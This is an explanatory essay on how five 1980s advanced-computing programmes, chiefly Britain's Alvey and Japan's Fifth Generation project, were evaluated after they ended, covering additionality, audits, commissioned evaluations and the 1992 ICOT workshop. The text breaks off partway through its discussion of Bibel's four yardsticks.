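# How large government computing initiatives were evaluated after they ended

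## The five programmes and the basic terms of evaluation

Between 1982 and 1984 Japan, Britain, the United States and the European Community each began a large publicly funded programme of research into advanced computing and machine intelligence. A group of American firms set up a joint research company with similar aims. An assessment of whether such a programme was worth the money, made after it has ended, is usually called an *ex post evaluation*. Its conclusion depends a good deal on who makes it and what they compare the results with. Governments are now funding a new round of AI institutes and computing schemes, so the earlier evaluations have practical as well as historical interest.

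### The programmes

The first programme was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started and funded. It ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about ¥54 billion, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. A new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), led the work. Japanese firms in joint projects had usually done their shares of the research separately, but ICOT had a central research centre and also contracted work out to companies, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985). The technical aim was a new kind of computer for "knowledge-based information processing", meaning roughly that the machine would draw conclusions from stored facts and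 rules. MITI also wanted Japan to advance as a technological power while making an international contribution, and it chose the name "Fifth Generation" to suggest pioneering work by world standards.

Britain's Alvey Programme (1983 to 1988) was named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive whose committee proposed it. The government told Parliament that it would cost about £350 million over five years (Hansard, 1983). The state would pay for all £50 million of the university research and half of the £300 million of research done by firms, or £200 million in total. The Department of Industry paid the largest share of the public money, the Ministry of Defence and the Department of Education and Science paid the rest, and a small directorate under Brian Oakley ran the programme. It covered software engineering, very large scale integration (putting ever more circuitry on a chip), man-machine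 interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Georghiou (2018) recalls in *To every thing there is a season* that this last term replaced "artificial intelligence", which a hostile official review had discredited in Britain in 1973. The research was *pre-competitive*, meaning that rival firms did it together before the product stage, but it was meant to lead to goods and services that British firms could sell against foreign competition.

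In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the Department of Defense, provided and managed the money, while companies and universities did the research. DARPA's founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated a cost of about $600 million over the first five years, with spending rising from $50 million in fiscal 1984 to $150 million in 1986 and later sums depending on progress. The programme lasted until 1993, and War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website, puts the eventual total above $1 billion. The goal was "a broad line of machine intelligence technology" and demonstrations on three military problems: an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to assist in the cockpit, and a system for managing the battles of an aircraft-carrier group. DARPA hoped these would appeal to the Army, the Air Force and the Navy respectively,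 according to *Computer technology*, a review of the programme's history published in Issues in Science and Technology.

The European Community's programme was ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technologies. The Council of Ministers adopted it on 28 February 1984 as a ten-year effort. According to the Commission of the European Communities' *Bulletin of the European Communities* (1984), the first phase, from 1984 to 1988, would cost 1,500 million ECU (the Community's unit of account), half from the Community budget and half from the participants. In Hansard (1984), a British minister put this at some £850 million, well over twice the cost of Alvey. The Commission selected projects by open competition, and each project had to include at least two independent firms from different member states. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research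 and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, an entry in the Community's research database, lists three aims: to give European industry the basic technologies it would need in the 1990s, to promote cooperation between firms, and to prepare the way for international standards. The Council later extended the programme. CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)* covers a second phase from 1987 to 1992 with the same three aims, and CORDIS's *RTD programme in the field of information technologies (1990-1994)* covers a third.

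The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a private, for-profit research consortium whose shareholders were competing American computer and semiconductor firms. It is included with the four government programmes because it was a response to the same Japanese challenge and because different people judged it. Ministers, parliaments and public auditors could question the government programmes, while MCC answered to its member firms, which could stop funding it.

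William Norris of Control Data, a computer maker, conceived MCC in 1982, and Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA, ran it from January 1983. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* gives the number of early members as ten, and *Cooperation is key*, an interview with Inman, gives it as 13. *People to Watch* (Bivens, 1985) reported that a firm paid between $150,000 and $500,000 to join, depending on the date, then chose which projects to finance in return for exclusive rights to the results for three years. Multinational Monitor (1984) forecast an annual budget of $50 million to $100 million. Bivens gave an internal project budget of $30 million for 1984 and $65 million by 1986. Private industry alone paid for the research in the early years, but the state university and private contractors offered MCC a $22 million building in Austin at a rent of $1 a year.

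### What success meant at the start

Japan disclosed its plan in 1981, before it had a machine to show, and the other programmes were reactions to that plan. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, Alvey (1983) described his committee as the government's response to the Japanese programme. The minister, Lord Trefgarne, told the House of Lords that Japan's programme was a major national initiative that individual companies could not be expected to answer alone. When a peer asked how much the Japanese were spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, though he felt sure that the sum was "fairly substantial".

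The Commission spoke of closing the gap with American and Japanese competitors and perhaps overtaking them. European firms then held only 10 per cent of the world information technology market. Etienne Davignon, whose persistence had got ESPRIT through the budget disputes, said that Europe now meant to equal the Japanese and the Americans in its "level of activity", an odd target because a government can reach it simply by spending enough.

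The American programmes differed in how openly they cited Japan. DARPA based its argument on military need, and the executive summary of its plan does not mention Japan. DARPA officials had noticed that computers with rigid programs failed when an enemy did something unexpected, and they gave the example of a radar that lost all four aircraft it was tracking because the pilots suddenly split formation. Fear of Japan was nonetheless strong in Washington. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's 1983 book on the Fifth Generation was thought essential reading in Congress, and DARPA promised civilian spin-offs as well as weapons. At MCC, Norris recruited his partners by reminding them of the Japanese plan, and Inman told Bivens that the consortium could develop technology "as good as the Japanese and their Fifth Generation project".

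How much of this Japan caused is open to doubt. A contributor to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a paper from the Japanese project's final evaluation, credited one Japanese conference with the founding of both ESPRIT and Alvey. That evaluation counted influence abroad in the project's favour, so the claim calls for some caution. The Commission's account focuses on older European weaknesses, such as research confined within national borders and heavy dependence on imported computers.

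Success, then, meant several things, each of which requires different evidence. Catching up depends on what rivals do, so a programme can deliver everything it planned and still leave its industry further behind. Prestige, which mattered most openly in Japan, depends on the opinion of foreigners. Military use requires the armed services to adopt the technology. Collaboration looks the easiest to demonstrate, but it is also easy to overrate. ESPRIT funded only projects that included firms from at least two countries, so a count of cross-border projects at the end would show only that the Commission had applied this rule.

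### Evaluation before, during and after

In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the new national programmes' success in meeting their national aims and research goals "remains undetermined". The programmes were still running, and evaluating a programme at that stage differs from evaluating it after it ends.

An evaluation before a programme (*ex ante*) is used to decide whether to start it, and has to rely on forecasts or a small trial. The Community ran a pilot of 38 projects in 1983 to test the arrangements for ESPRIT. The programme was to last ten years, but the Commission requested money for only five, on the grounds that nobody could forecast reliably beyond that. An evaluation during a programme (*interim* or *mid-term*) is used to decide whether to continue or change it. ESPRIT had one built in, due after 30 months or once the Community had committed 60 per cent of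 the money. An evaluation after a programme (*ex post*) can draw on the results that have appeared so far, but it comes too late to help that programme's managers. *Real-time evaluation* is meant both to help the managers and to cover the results. Evaluators work alongside the programme, report to its managers as it goes, and report again at the end. Georghiou and colleagues from the universities of Manchester and Sussex evaluated Alvey this way from 1983 to 1990.

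In the introduction to a collection of papers from the European Commission's institute for technology studies (IPTS 1999), Commission officials wanted evaluation both to improve programmes while they ran and to influence the design of the next ones. The second purpose is harder to achieve because a new programme can begin before the previous one ends. ESPRIT's second phase dates from 1987 and its first ended in 1988, so a final report on the first phase could not have shaped the launch of the second.

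Evaluators also distinguish four things they might look at. *Inputs* are the resources a programme uses, which for ESPRIT's first phase were 1,500 million ECU and about 10,000 person-years of technical work. *Outputs* are the direct products, such as a prototype, a method for designing chips or a published paper. *Outcomes* are the changes that follow among the people and firms who use the outputs, such as a manufacturer adopting the method. *Impacts* are the wider and slower effects on an economy, an army or a society, such as a rise in Europe's 10 per cent share of the world market. Each step from inputs to impacts is closer to what ministers wanted but harder to attribute to the programme.

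### Goal attainment, the counterfactual and additionality

The simplest test is *goal attainment*, or whether the programme reached the targets it set itself. It works well where the target is a number, as with the Fifth Generation project's hardware speed, which its planners stated in millions of logical inferences per second (MLIPS). It works badly for an aim like "perhaps overtake". Even when a programme clearly reached its target, the test doesn't show whether the target was worth reaching or would have been reached without the programme.

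The second of these requires a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the programme. *Additionality* is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. *Attribution* means working out how much of an observed result the programme caused. If a country's computer exports double in the years after a research programme, the research may have contributed, but so may better factories, better marketing or a weaker currency. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly found it difficult to credit the growing market success of French, British and Japanese firms to research or to any other single factor.

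*Input additionality* is the extra resources that went into research because of the public money. In an invented example, a government gives firms a grant of 100 million, and the firms add 100 million of their own. Without the grant, they would have spent 120 million of their own on the same kind of research. Total spending is therefore 200 million instead of 120 million, and the input additionality is 80 million.

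| Invented figures, in millions | Grant | Firms' own money | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Without it (counterfactual) | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Difference | +100 | −20 | +80 |

Total research rises from 120 to 200 million, so each unit of grant adds 80/100 = 0.8 units of new research. The remaining 0.2 replaces money that the firms would have spent anyway. The project accounts would not show this, because they would record 100 million of private money beside 100 million of public money, which looks like full commitment from industry. When the state pays half, as it did in Alvey's industrial projects and normally did in ESPRIT, the accounts must show this equal split whatever the firms would have spent without the grant.

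The result depends on the 120 million, the only figure that nobody can observe. If the firms would have spent 200 million without help, the grant adds nothing. If they would have spent only 70 million, it adds 1.3 units of spending for each unit granted, because it has drawn in extra private money.

*Output additionality* applies the same comparison to results. If, again with invented numbers, the firms complete ten prototypes with the grant and would have completed nine without it, the grant has raised research spending by two thirds but added only one prototype. That could easily happen if the firms would have paid for their best ideas themselves and used the grant for weaker ones. Some evaluators add a third kind, *behavioural additionality*, for lasting changes in how the supported organisations work.

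Public spending also has a counterfactual. The British government told Parliament that its £200 million for Alvey would come from existing departmental budgets, so a full account of what the programme added would have to subtract what those departments would otherwise have bought.

Additionality became a framework for evaluation in Britain in the early 1980s, according to Terttu Luukkonen, a Finnish researcher who traced its history in the IPTS collection. It was first used to justify public support for company research on economic grounds. A firm cannot capture all the benefits of its discoveries, because some reach people who paid nothing (*spillovers*), so firms left to themselves will do too little research. The argument for collaborative programmes is slightly different. Knowledge is costly to pass between organisations, and a programme may be needed to get them to share it.

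Rémi Barré, then director of a French institute for science indicators, doubted in the same collection that anyone could measure the effects of research on society in this way. He argued that this would require a model of the whole system as it would have been without the research, and that innovation is too irregular, and depends too much on skills and contacts, for such a model to exist. This is a strong objection to a single figure for a programme's effect on the economy, but it has less force against narrower questions. Evaluators can at least investigate whether a particular firm would have started a particular project without a grant, by asking the firm or by looking at similar firms that got no money.

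Luukkonen worried that additionality could be high for bad reasons. She sorted publicly supported research by whether the firm would have done it anyway and whether it mattered to the firm's strategy. The ideal is important research that would not otherwise have happened. Important research that the firm would have done regardless is *substitution*, because public money replaces private money. Research that happened only because of the grant and matters little to the firm is *trivial*, but it still scores well on additionality.

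British ministers had met this problem in 1983, before there were settled terms for it. Alvey's committee had recommended that the state pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects. The government set the rate at 50 per cent for all of them because, Trefgarne said, companies with a stake of only 10 per cent might pursue "research projects just for the sake of research". Peers objected that firms might not take on some vital work at 50 per cent, and that smaller firms might stay away. Both concerns were reasonable, since a low rate of support tends to attract firms that would have done the research anyway, while a high rate attracts firms with little interest in it.

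Another difficulty is what Luukkonen called "strategic blind spots". Evidence about a project's value to a firm usually comes from the firm. If its managers don't see that a technology will matter in ten years, they will describe research on it as unimportant, and an evaluator who believes them will label the work that most needed public money "trivial".

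## Alvey: a public audit in 1988 and a commissioned evaluation in 1991

Parliament's auditors and university researchers hired by the programme's funders each assessed Alvey. The National Audit Office published *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* in March 1988, three months before the programme was due to end. It examined how a government department had used public money. The researchers published their final report, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy et al., 1991), three years later. They had a wider brief and far more time, and most of the evidence about Alvey's results comes from them.

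### The audit

A *value-for-money audit* goes beyond checking the accounts to examine whether officials spent the money economically, efficiently and effectively. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs from both sides of the House of Commons, can then question the senior official responsible and publish its conclusions, to which the Treasury replies. It did so for Alvey, and its report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), runs to 57 pages and was the committee's fifty-first of the session.

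Robert Sheldon, the committee's chairman, described its method to MPs in a debate recorded in Hansard (1989). The committee wanted clear objectives, monitoring while a programme ran and a final assessment of the results, so that it could compare what a department had achieved with what it had set out to do. It did not question government policy, so its members could ask only whether the department had run Alvey well. Ministers decided whether the state should pay rival firms to do research together and whether it should go on doing so after 1988.

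Alvey's achievements were difficult to compare with its objectives. Ministers broadly wanted a more competitive industry, but Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, found that the Alvey committee's report had not stated the programme's objectives. He interviewed 61 people while the programme was still running and concluded that the largest firms had used this gap to steer the technical work towards their own short-term interests in defence and telecommunications. Insiders disagreed sharply about this. A spokesman for a leading software house told Keliher that the support for specialised chips, which took more than £70 million of public money, was "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse", and a senior government technologist answered with an obscenity.

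The achievements were hard to judge too, because the audit came early. The Alvey directorate started its last project at the end of 1986, and projects typically lasted about three years, according to *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (1993) by Tim Ray, one of the university evaluators. By his figure, the last projects were less than half finished when the auditors reported. At that point, an auditor could assess how the department chose projects, signed contracts and monitored the work, but could say little about the value of the research.

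Brian Oakley, who directed the programme from 1983 to 1987, later admitted that he had made an expensive mistake by buying a new and untried British computer, the GEC Series 63, in bulk for Alvey's researchers out of patriotism. In *The Alvey Programme*, a review of the history that Oakley wrote with the journalist Kenneth Owen, Nicholas Ostler (1990) complained that the book gave no figure for the loss, either in pounds or in wasted years of work. Ostler, a former official in the directorate that succeeded Alvey's, doubted whether Oakley had ever asked how large the loss was.

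Parliament gave little attention to the committee's findings on Alvey. When the Commons debated the committee's work in November 1989, the motion covered 48 reports, including the one on Alvey, but singled out six others.

### How the evaluators worked

The Department of Trade and Industry and the research council that paid for Alvey's university work commissioned the 1991 evaluation. Both had funded the programme, so they had some interest in a good result. The evaluators still published an unfavourable verdict on the aim that ministers had cared about most, which suggests they were independent.

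Cunningham and Gök (2012), in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Policies to Support Collaboration for R&D*, treat the exercise as a milestone because Alvey was one of the first large programmes to be evaluated independently by a team of outside experts. The team started in 1983, so it could record how people worked at the time instead of asking them to remember it five years later. Such records provide a benchmark, but a team that follows only the participants still has no counterfactual.

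According to Cunningham and Gök, the evaluators examined how far the Alvey programme had met its broader objectives and drew lessons for industrialists, academics, administrators and policy-makers. Among other things, they asked whether projects had reached their technical goals and whether the number of researchers in key fields had grown. They did not set out to measure the programme's effect on the economy.

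The evaluators used *co-nomination analysis* to study the links between researchers. Each respondent names the people whose work is most closely related to their own. If a respondent names both Smith and Jones, the analyst draws a line between Smith and Jones, and the line gets thicker as more respondents name the same pair. The result is a map of whose work the members of a research community regard as related. If company researchers and academics appear in separate clusters at first and in shared clusters later, the two groups have probably moved closer. The method cannot show whether any useful knowledge passed between researchers.

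In March 1989, the team set out the evaluation's aims, achievements and lessons in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989), a twelve-page paper for the United Nations. The full report, of more than 200 pages, followed two years later.

### What they found

Alvey started more than 300 projects, almost 200 of which combined industrial and academic teams. The evaluators judged the programme "particularly successful in nurturing links between academia and industry", as Cunningham and Gök quote them. Company teams gained more from working with academics than academics gained in access to industrial expertise. Firms shared rather little know-how with each other.

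That last finding matters because, in Ray's account, the programme's designers had assumed that firms would share knowledge and produce it jointly. The government paid nothing until every partner had signed an agreement on who would own the results. Firms were cautious about signing, and many projects started late because the partners were arguing over drafts. For some participants, especially small firms and those in small projects, the overheads of collaborating outweighed the benefits.

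The evaluators counted the strengthening of Britain's research community as one of Alvey's major successes. The programme had increased the number of information technology researchers and opened new channels between companies and universities. The evaluators also told policy-makers that research support should at the very least be accompanied by action on skills shortages. In a July 1989 Commons debate, the MP Kenneth Warren cited an estimate that Britain lacked 19,000 skilled computing staff and would lack more than 35,000 within a year (Hansard, 1989).

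Assessments of Alvey's technology depend on whether the measure is research results or industrial use. Ray lists meeting research targets among the programme's main achievements. Ostler, judging by what had reached industry, wrote that Britain had less of a chip industry than at the outset and that software engineering was no closer to methods that firms could adopt. He acknowledged that Alvey had completed "a respectable body of research work". Both views can be right, because a team can meet its target while the industry meant to use the result shrinks.

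The evaluators called the commercial result the programme's "major disappointment". Ray quotes their final report as saying that, by all the major indicators, Britain's information technology sector became less competitive during Alvey's lifetime. British firms lost market share, and foreign companies bought all or part of some of the largest. Ministers did not get the outcome they had wanted, but the decline might have been worse without Alvey. Because the evaluators had no comparison group, they could not determine whether the programme reduced the decline, or by how much.

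The evaluators still considered Alvey value for money. Cunningham and Gök report that the balance of costs and benefits was favourable for the great majority of academic teams and about three quarters of industrial ones. However, a project can benefit a team without benefiting the public overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm and the state split the £2 million cost of a project equally, and the firm gains £1.4 million from the results. Counting only its own spending, the firm is £0.4 million better off, but the firm and the state together are £0.6 million worse off unless other people benefit by at least that much. Those wider benefits are the usual reason for subsidising research, and they are the hardest to observe by asking the participants.

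### Oakley's explanation

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley accepted that the programme had not yet led to many commercially successful new products, though he thought it had improved collaboration, trained a pool of skilled technologists and brought new techniques into industry. His explanation was that research support cannot create a high-technology industry by itself, because firms put research into production only if the conditions for investment are good, and in Britain high interest rates had discouraged investment for many years. He thought governments could help by keeping capital affordable and by paying for education, training and communications.

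There is a good deal to support this account of what happened to the industry. The evaluators told policy-makers that support for pre-competitive research was necessary but not enough to make a whole sector competitive. They also asked them to look seriously at the need for "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait for a return. A research programme of Alvey's size could hardly make up for a high cost of borrowing across the whole economy.

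The interest-rate explanation fits less well with what happened inside the projects. Ray lists several obstacles that had little to do with interest rates. Some firms had poor links between their research laboratories and their factories, and some technical problems could not be solved. A firm that wanted to change a project because its market had moved needed the agreement of its partners and of the government. Academic and commercial partners wanted different things, and partners who withdrew left the rest in difficulty. High interest rates may have made withdrawals more common, but they do not explain why Alvey's projects were so hard to change.

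Some of these obstacles came from choices that Oakley or his colleagues had made. Oakley was so keen on cooperation that he did not insist on a lead partner in each project, and he later conceded that projects without strong management tended to have weak cooperation. The earlier committee had made a larger choice when it decided to talk about enabling technologies. At its first meeting, John Alvey argued for about an hour that it should start from the market and present something like a business case, but he gave up and agreed. Ostler, who quotes this from the book, thought the resulting programme suited academics and planners better than company managers, whose problem was usually how to use new techniques, not how to invent them.

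Japan offers a rough test of Oakley's argument. Ray credits Japan with tax incentives for research, relatively patient capital and a home market more than twice the size of Britain's, which is close to what Oakley wanted. Yet he found that Japan had not solved the problem of turning basic collaborative research into products either. Its more successful joint projects had worked closer to the market. If Ray is right, the distance between Alvey's research and any product helped cause the disappointment, and a better investment climate would have solved only part of the problem.

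A stronger test would compare firms within Britain. If capital was the main obstacle, firms that could raise it cheaply should have brought more Alvey research to market than firms with similar projects that could not. A national average cannot test this because every firm in it faced the same interest rates.

Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, told the Commons in April 1983 that Alvey would "ensure for British industry secure access to the new technology", a statement Ostler quotes. Oakley blamed interest rates, but Keliher describes rising rates as a grievance of manufacturers in 1980, so the problem was visible well before anyone approved the programme. Oakley's argument explains part of the result. It is a reasonable defence of Oakley himself, who had no say over interest rates, but a poor defence of the government, which did.

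### The decision on a successor

Both judgements came too late to affect the decision on what should follow Alvey. Discussion of a successor had begun by October 1985, when a minister told the Commons that researchers were forming their views and that the government would weigh these against European proposals (Hansard, 1985). A committee under the industrialist Sir Austin Bide started work early in 1986, less than two years after Alvey's first major project was announced. It asked for $1.5 billion over five years, $800 million for research and $700 million for applications (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). In November 1987 the government was still considering the proposals (Hansard, 1987).

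In January 1988, two months before the audit and three years before the final evaluation, the new trade and industry secretary, Lord Young, published a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, which turned his department away from subsidising industry and towards advice, training and the spread of existing technology. Ostler puts the national programme that followed Alvey at less than £60 million over three years, or under £20 million a year, compared with the about £40 million a year that Alvey had received from the state. Warren told the Commons in 1989 that the Bide committee had received no response.

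In *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (1994), Ringrose, who interviewed eighty people for a study of British policy on ESPRIT, attributes the decision to ministers' wish to spend less on research and to avoid paying at home for work that ESPRIT would fund. A Treasury rule strengthened this preference. When the Community's research spending rose above its 1984 level, the Treasury cut the department's money for national programmes in proportion, and the department had to bid to get any of it back. A favourable evaluation might have helped with such a bid, but only if it had existed by 1987.

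John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser, had already judged Alvey. He came from IBM and strongly supported information technology, but he thought that paying for pre-competitive research wasted public money because it added nothing to the economy. Ringrose cites an interview with him and press reports from December 1986, the month Alvey's last project started, so his opinion can have owed little to the programme's results. He may have been right, but he was relying on a general view of how research reaches the market.

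The evaluators reported to managers during their work, so interim findings could have reached officials earlier. Their influence on what officials did is hard to see. The 1991 report concluded that more flexible funding would have let a greater variety of projects and institutions take part. But the successor programme limited payments to firms much more tightly than Alvey had, and Ostler reported disappointing take-up.

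The best argument for this outcome came from Timothy Walker, who had been Oakley's deputy and ran the successor programme. Oakley and Owen's book quotes him, and Ostler repeats the passage. Walker argued that if Alvey hadn't lowered the barriers to collaboration, "trying again won't help", and if it had, there was nothing left for a second programme to do. He made this argument after the decision, though. While it was still open, he had been trying to persuade ministers to pay for a larger national programme to fill the gaps in ESPRIT.

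Walker's argument works only if lowering barriers was Alvey's whole purpose and if barriers stay down once a programme has lowered them. Alvey was also supposed to train people and advance particular technologies, and that work does not end when companies learn to collaborate. The programme did well at joining firms to universities but less well at joining firms to each other. That mixed result would be a reason to run a different kind of programme, an option Walker's dilemma leaves out.

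Ostler objected that researchers could not plan when the government built up a research community and then cut off, by his estimate, 90 per cent of the money for collaboration within Britain. That estimate looks high, since his own figures for the two programmes imply that annual spending fell by something over half. He thought the state risked looking naive if it expected the market to fill the gap. But he also saw a case for the cut, because companies that had relied on public research money might do without it for some years, notice what they lacked, and then invest for sound commercial reasons.

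### Behavioural additionality

Walker and Ostler's underlying disagreement was about whether firms would keep working differently after the grants stopped. Neither had evidence on this, and the usual measures, input and output additionality, would not have provided any. A firm could show no additionality on either measure and still leave a programme with new research partners.

In *What difference does it make?*, Buisseret, Cameron and Georghiou (1995) proposed widening the idea of additionality to include the effect of public support on how firms behave, as well as its direct effect on how much research they do. Luke Georghiou had been one of the Alvey evaluators. The three had large firms especially in mind, and said that evaluators should look at such a firm's whole portfolio of research projects and its technology strategy.

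Evaluators need to consider a firm's whole research portfolio because a grant for one project can affect the others. Suppose a firm with 20 research projects wins a grant for one it would have done anyway. An evaluator who looks only at that project will conclude that the grant added nothing, but the firm may use the money it saved to start another. If the grant instead funds a project the firm would not otherwise have done, that project may look like a pure addition even though the firm dropped another to free staff for it.

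Bill Fawcett, who ran Alvey's chip programme, observed that if public money was paying GEC and Plessey, two large electronics companies, for things they would not otherwise do, "either Alvey has got something wrong or GEC and Plessey have". Spillovers could mean that neither was wrong, since they can make it sensible for a firm to refuse a piece of research and for the state to pay for it. Another possibility, behavioural additionality, is that the firm may have misjudged what it is capable of and will choose differently once it has tried.

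Gök, in *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, credits the idea of behavioural additionality with directing attention to what happens inside a firm. Older measures covered only the money going in and the products coming out. Evaluators could now count learning as a result in itself. But he also found that people used the term in at least four ways. The table applies each to an imaginary company in Alvey.

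| Meaning of "behavioural additionality" | What an Alvey company would need to show |
|---|---|
| An extension of input additionality | The grant led it to put more resources into joint research |
| A change in research behaviour that does not last | It worked with a university while the grant ran |
| A change in research behaviour that lasts | It went on working with universities after the grant ended |
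| A change in the firm's general conduct | It now plans and manages its business differently |

The verdict can depend on which of these meanings the evaluator uses. Alvey's funding depended largely on forming a consortium, so nearly every company in a joint project would satisfy the second meaning, however little it had learned. The third is much harder to satisfy, and it bears on Walker's argument. To test it, an evaluator would have to return some years after the last payment and preferably also visit similar firms that had received nothing. An evaluator who does not specify the meaning can judge a weak programme a success, because some behaviour will almost always have changed.

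Better wording would solve only part of the problem. Gök read 33 evaluations that used the concept and again found at least four meanings, which only partly matched those in the academic literature. He also thought that evaluators had returned to the old method on a smaller scale. For instance, they measured collaboration by how much a firm spent on it or how many partners it had, and so learned little about how the firm collaborated. He proposed studying *organisational routines*, a company's settled ways of doing things, over time. The evaluator would trace each point at which the firm could have acted differently, instead of comparing the firm with and without a grant at a single date. This is closer to how companies change, but it is difficult because the evaluator would have to find out what a firm nearly did as well as what it did.

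In *The use of behavioural additionality evaluation in innovation policy making*, Gök and Edler later analysed 171 evaluations of innovation policy to see how evaluators and policy-makers used the concept. They saw changing the behaviour of firms and other organisations as the main aim of innovation policy. On that view, an evaluator has to ask whether the change was good. Keliher thought that Alvey had left an industry dominated by defence contractors more dependent on the government than before. If he was right, the programme had changed how firms behaved, and the change was quite possibly a lasting one. An evaluator who asked only whether behaviour had changed would have to count this in the programme's favour.

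## Japan's Fifth Generation project: judged by collaborators and a ministry committee, 1992 to 1997

Most of the people who judged Japan's Fifth Generation project had helped to plan it, worked on it or collaborated with it, whereas Alvey's funders hired university researchers to follow that programme from its first year. A committee of MITI, the ministry behind the Japanese project, examined it from November 1991 to March 1993. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, invited foreign scientists to evaluate it at a closed workshop in June 1992. Economic studies followed in 1996 and 1997, some of them by people with ties to the ministry.

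### The workshop of 3 June 1992

ICOT held its evaluation workshop for the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project in Tokyo, during the conference at which it demonstrated its final results. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the workshop was meant to gather opinions that the Japanese evaluators could use in their final report and to thank the foreign scientists for ten years of cooperation. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the director of ICOT's research centre, chaired it. Ten speakers from abroad had ten minutes each, plus five for questions. After supper, a MITI official talked about the ministry's plan to give the project's software away.

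The organisers closed the meeting so that everyone could speak freely, but they had also chosen a friendly panel. Fuchi and his colleague Shunichi Uchida wrote in ICOT's *Preface* (1992) to the proceedings that they had asked researchers who had collaborated with the project to give presentations. They still printed what these researchers wrote, some of it unflattering. ICOT's *Proceedings of the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* contains fifteen reports by foreign participants and contributions from two other foreign experts.

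Ehud Shapiro of the Weizmann Institute in Israel gave the least flattering account of the meeting itself. He specialized in logic programming, the method on which ICOT had based the project. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them. Shapiro (1992) wrote that the workshop looked like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two MITI officials in the audience, with the "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and urge the officials to keep ICOT going. But he added that, as far as he knew, the speakers had not coordinated what they said, so "perhaps the opinions expressed were sensible after all".

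The ten collaborators' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even though they had not consulted each other. They had worked with ICOT and mostly shared its belief in logic programming, so they would probably have praised it whether it had done well or only moderately. Shapiro also had something to gain. He suggested that ICOT pay research groups around the world about ¥10 million a year each to apply its software, and his own group was the kind that could have applied.

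The speakers' criticisms carry more weight, because friends of the project had little reason to invent them. By Shapiro's account, most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some thought investing so much in the hardware had been a mistake. They seemed to agree that ICOT had reduced its own influence by producing software that ran only on its own machines. Shapiro believed the project had fully achieved the two goals he had noted on a visit in 1982, an integrated system and greater prestige for Japan. He had also hoped that ten years would show beyond doubt that logic programming was the better approach, but ICOT's applications showed only that it was practical.

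Shapiro blamed this partly on the short time left for applications once the machines were ready, but more on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed the applications. He thought that people who need an application should build it where they need it, and that nobody could fully evaluate ICOT's software until they did. The point applies to any programme that ends with a demonstration. When the builders of a system also choose and write the test programs, they can show that it works, but they learn little about whether anyone else would choose it over the alternatives.

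David Warren of the University of Bristol looked more closely at the hardware in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. ICOT had designed special computers to run logic programs, first with one processor and later with many working in parallel. Warren wrote that ordinary commercial machines improve so fast that a special design soon loses its lead. The latest general-purpose microprocessors already equalled or beat ICOT's single-processor machines on logic programs. He thought it very possible that commercial multiprocessors could come close to the parallel machines if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. He felt that ICOT had perhaps put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into the knowledge-processing applications central to the original idea.

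Even so, Warren judged the project "a considerable success", and thought that most fair-minded and properly informed observers would agree. He cited its effect on research worldwide and the fact that it had reached its main concrete target, a speed of "100 megalips plus". He also proposed a good test, comparing the project with similar efforts by similar institutions elsewhere. This rough comparison group would at least have separated what ICOT did well from what the whole field was achieving at the time.

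Evan Tick of the University of Oregon, who had spent a year at ICOT on an American research grant, described its effects on people in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992). He credited ICOT with getting engineers from rival companies to work together, connecting them with universities and foreign colleagues, and producing an unusually high proportion of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation. Several members had changed employers, which was rare under lifetime employment. These changes would count as behavioural additionality if the project caused them and if they lasted. Tick called his opinions unsubstantiated, and he attributed the loosening of lifetime employment mainly to larger forces in Japan that coincided with ICOT. He also wondered whether each generation would need a national project to create such networks. He guessed that the networks would weaken with age but stay in place,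 making a second project of that size unnecessary. Timothy Walker made much the same argument, more strongly, against a second Alvey.

### Bibel's four yardsticks

Wolfgang Bibel, of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, explained how he was judging the project before he gave his judgement. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he described four ways to judge a project of this size, named after the people who might use them, and pointed out that they give different results.

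| Yardstick | Question | Verdict in 1992, on Bibel's account |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | What share of the targets in the 1981 report did the project reach? | All the core ones; it had dropped some less central topics |
| Journalist | Did it live up to what the public expected? | A poor press in the United States and elsewhere |
| Economist | How much economic impact did the results have? | "Total failure", since the impact was probably close to zero |
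| Scientist | What changed, compared with a world in which the project never happened? | "Outstanding success" |

He chose the scientist's yardstick, and his reasons for setting the other three aside are of uneven quality.

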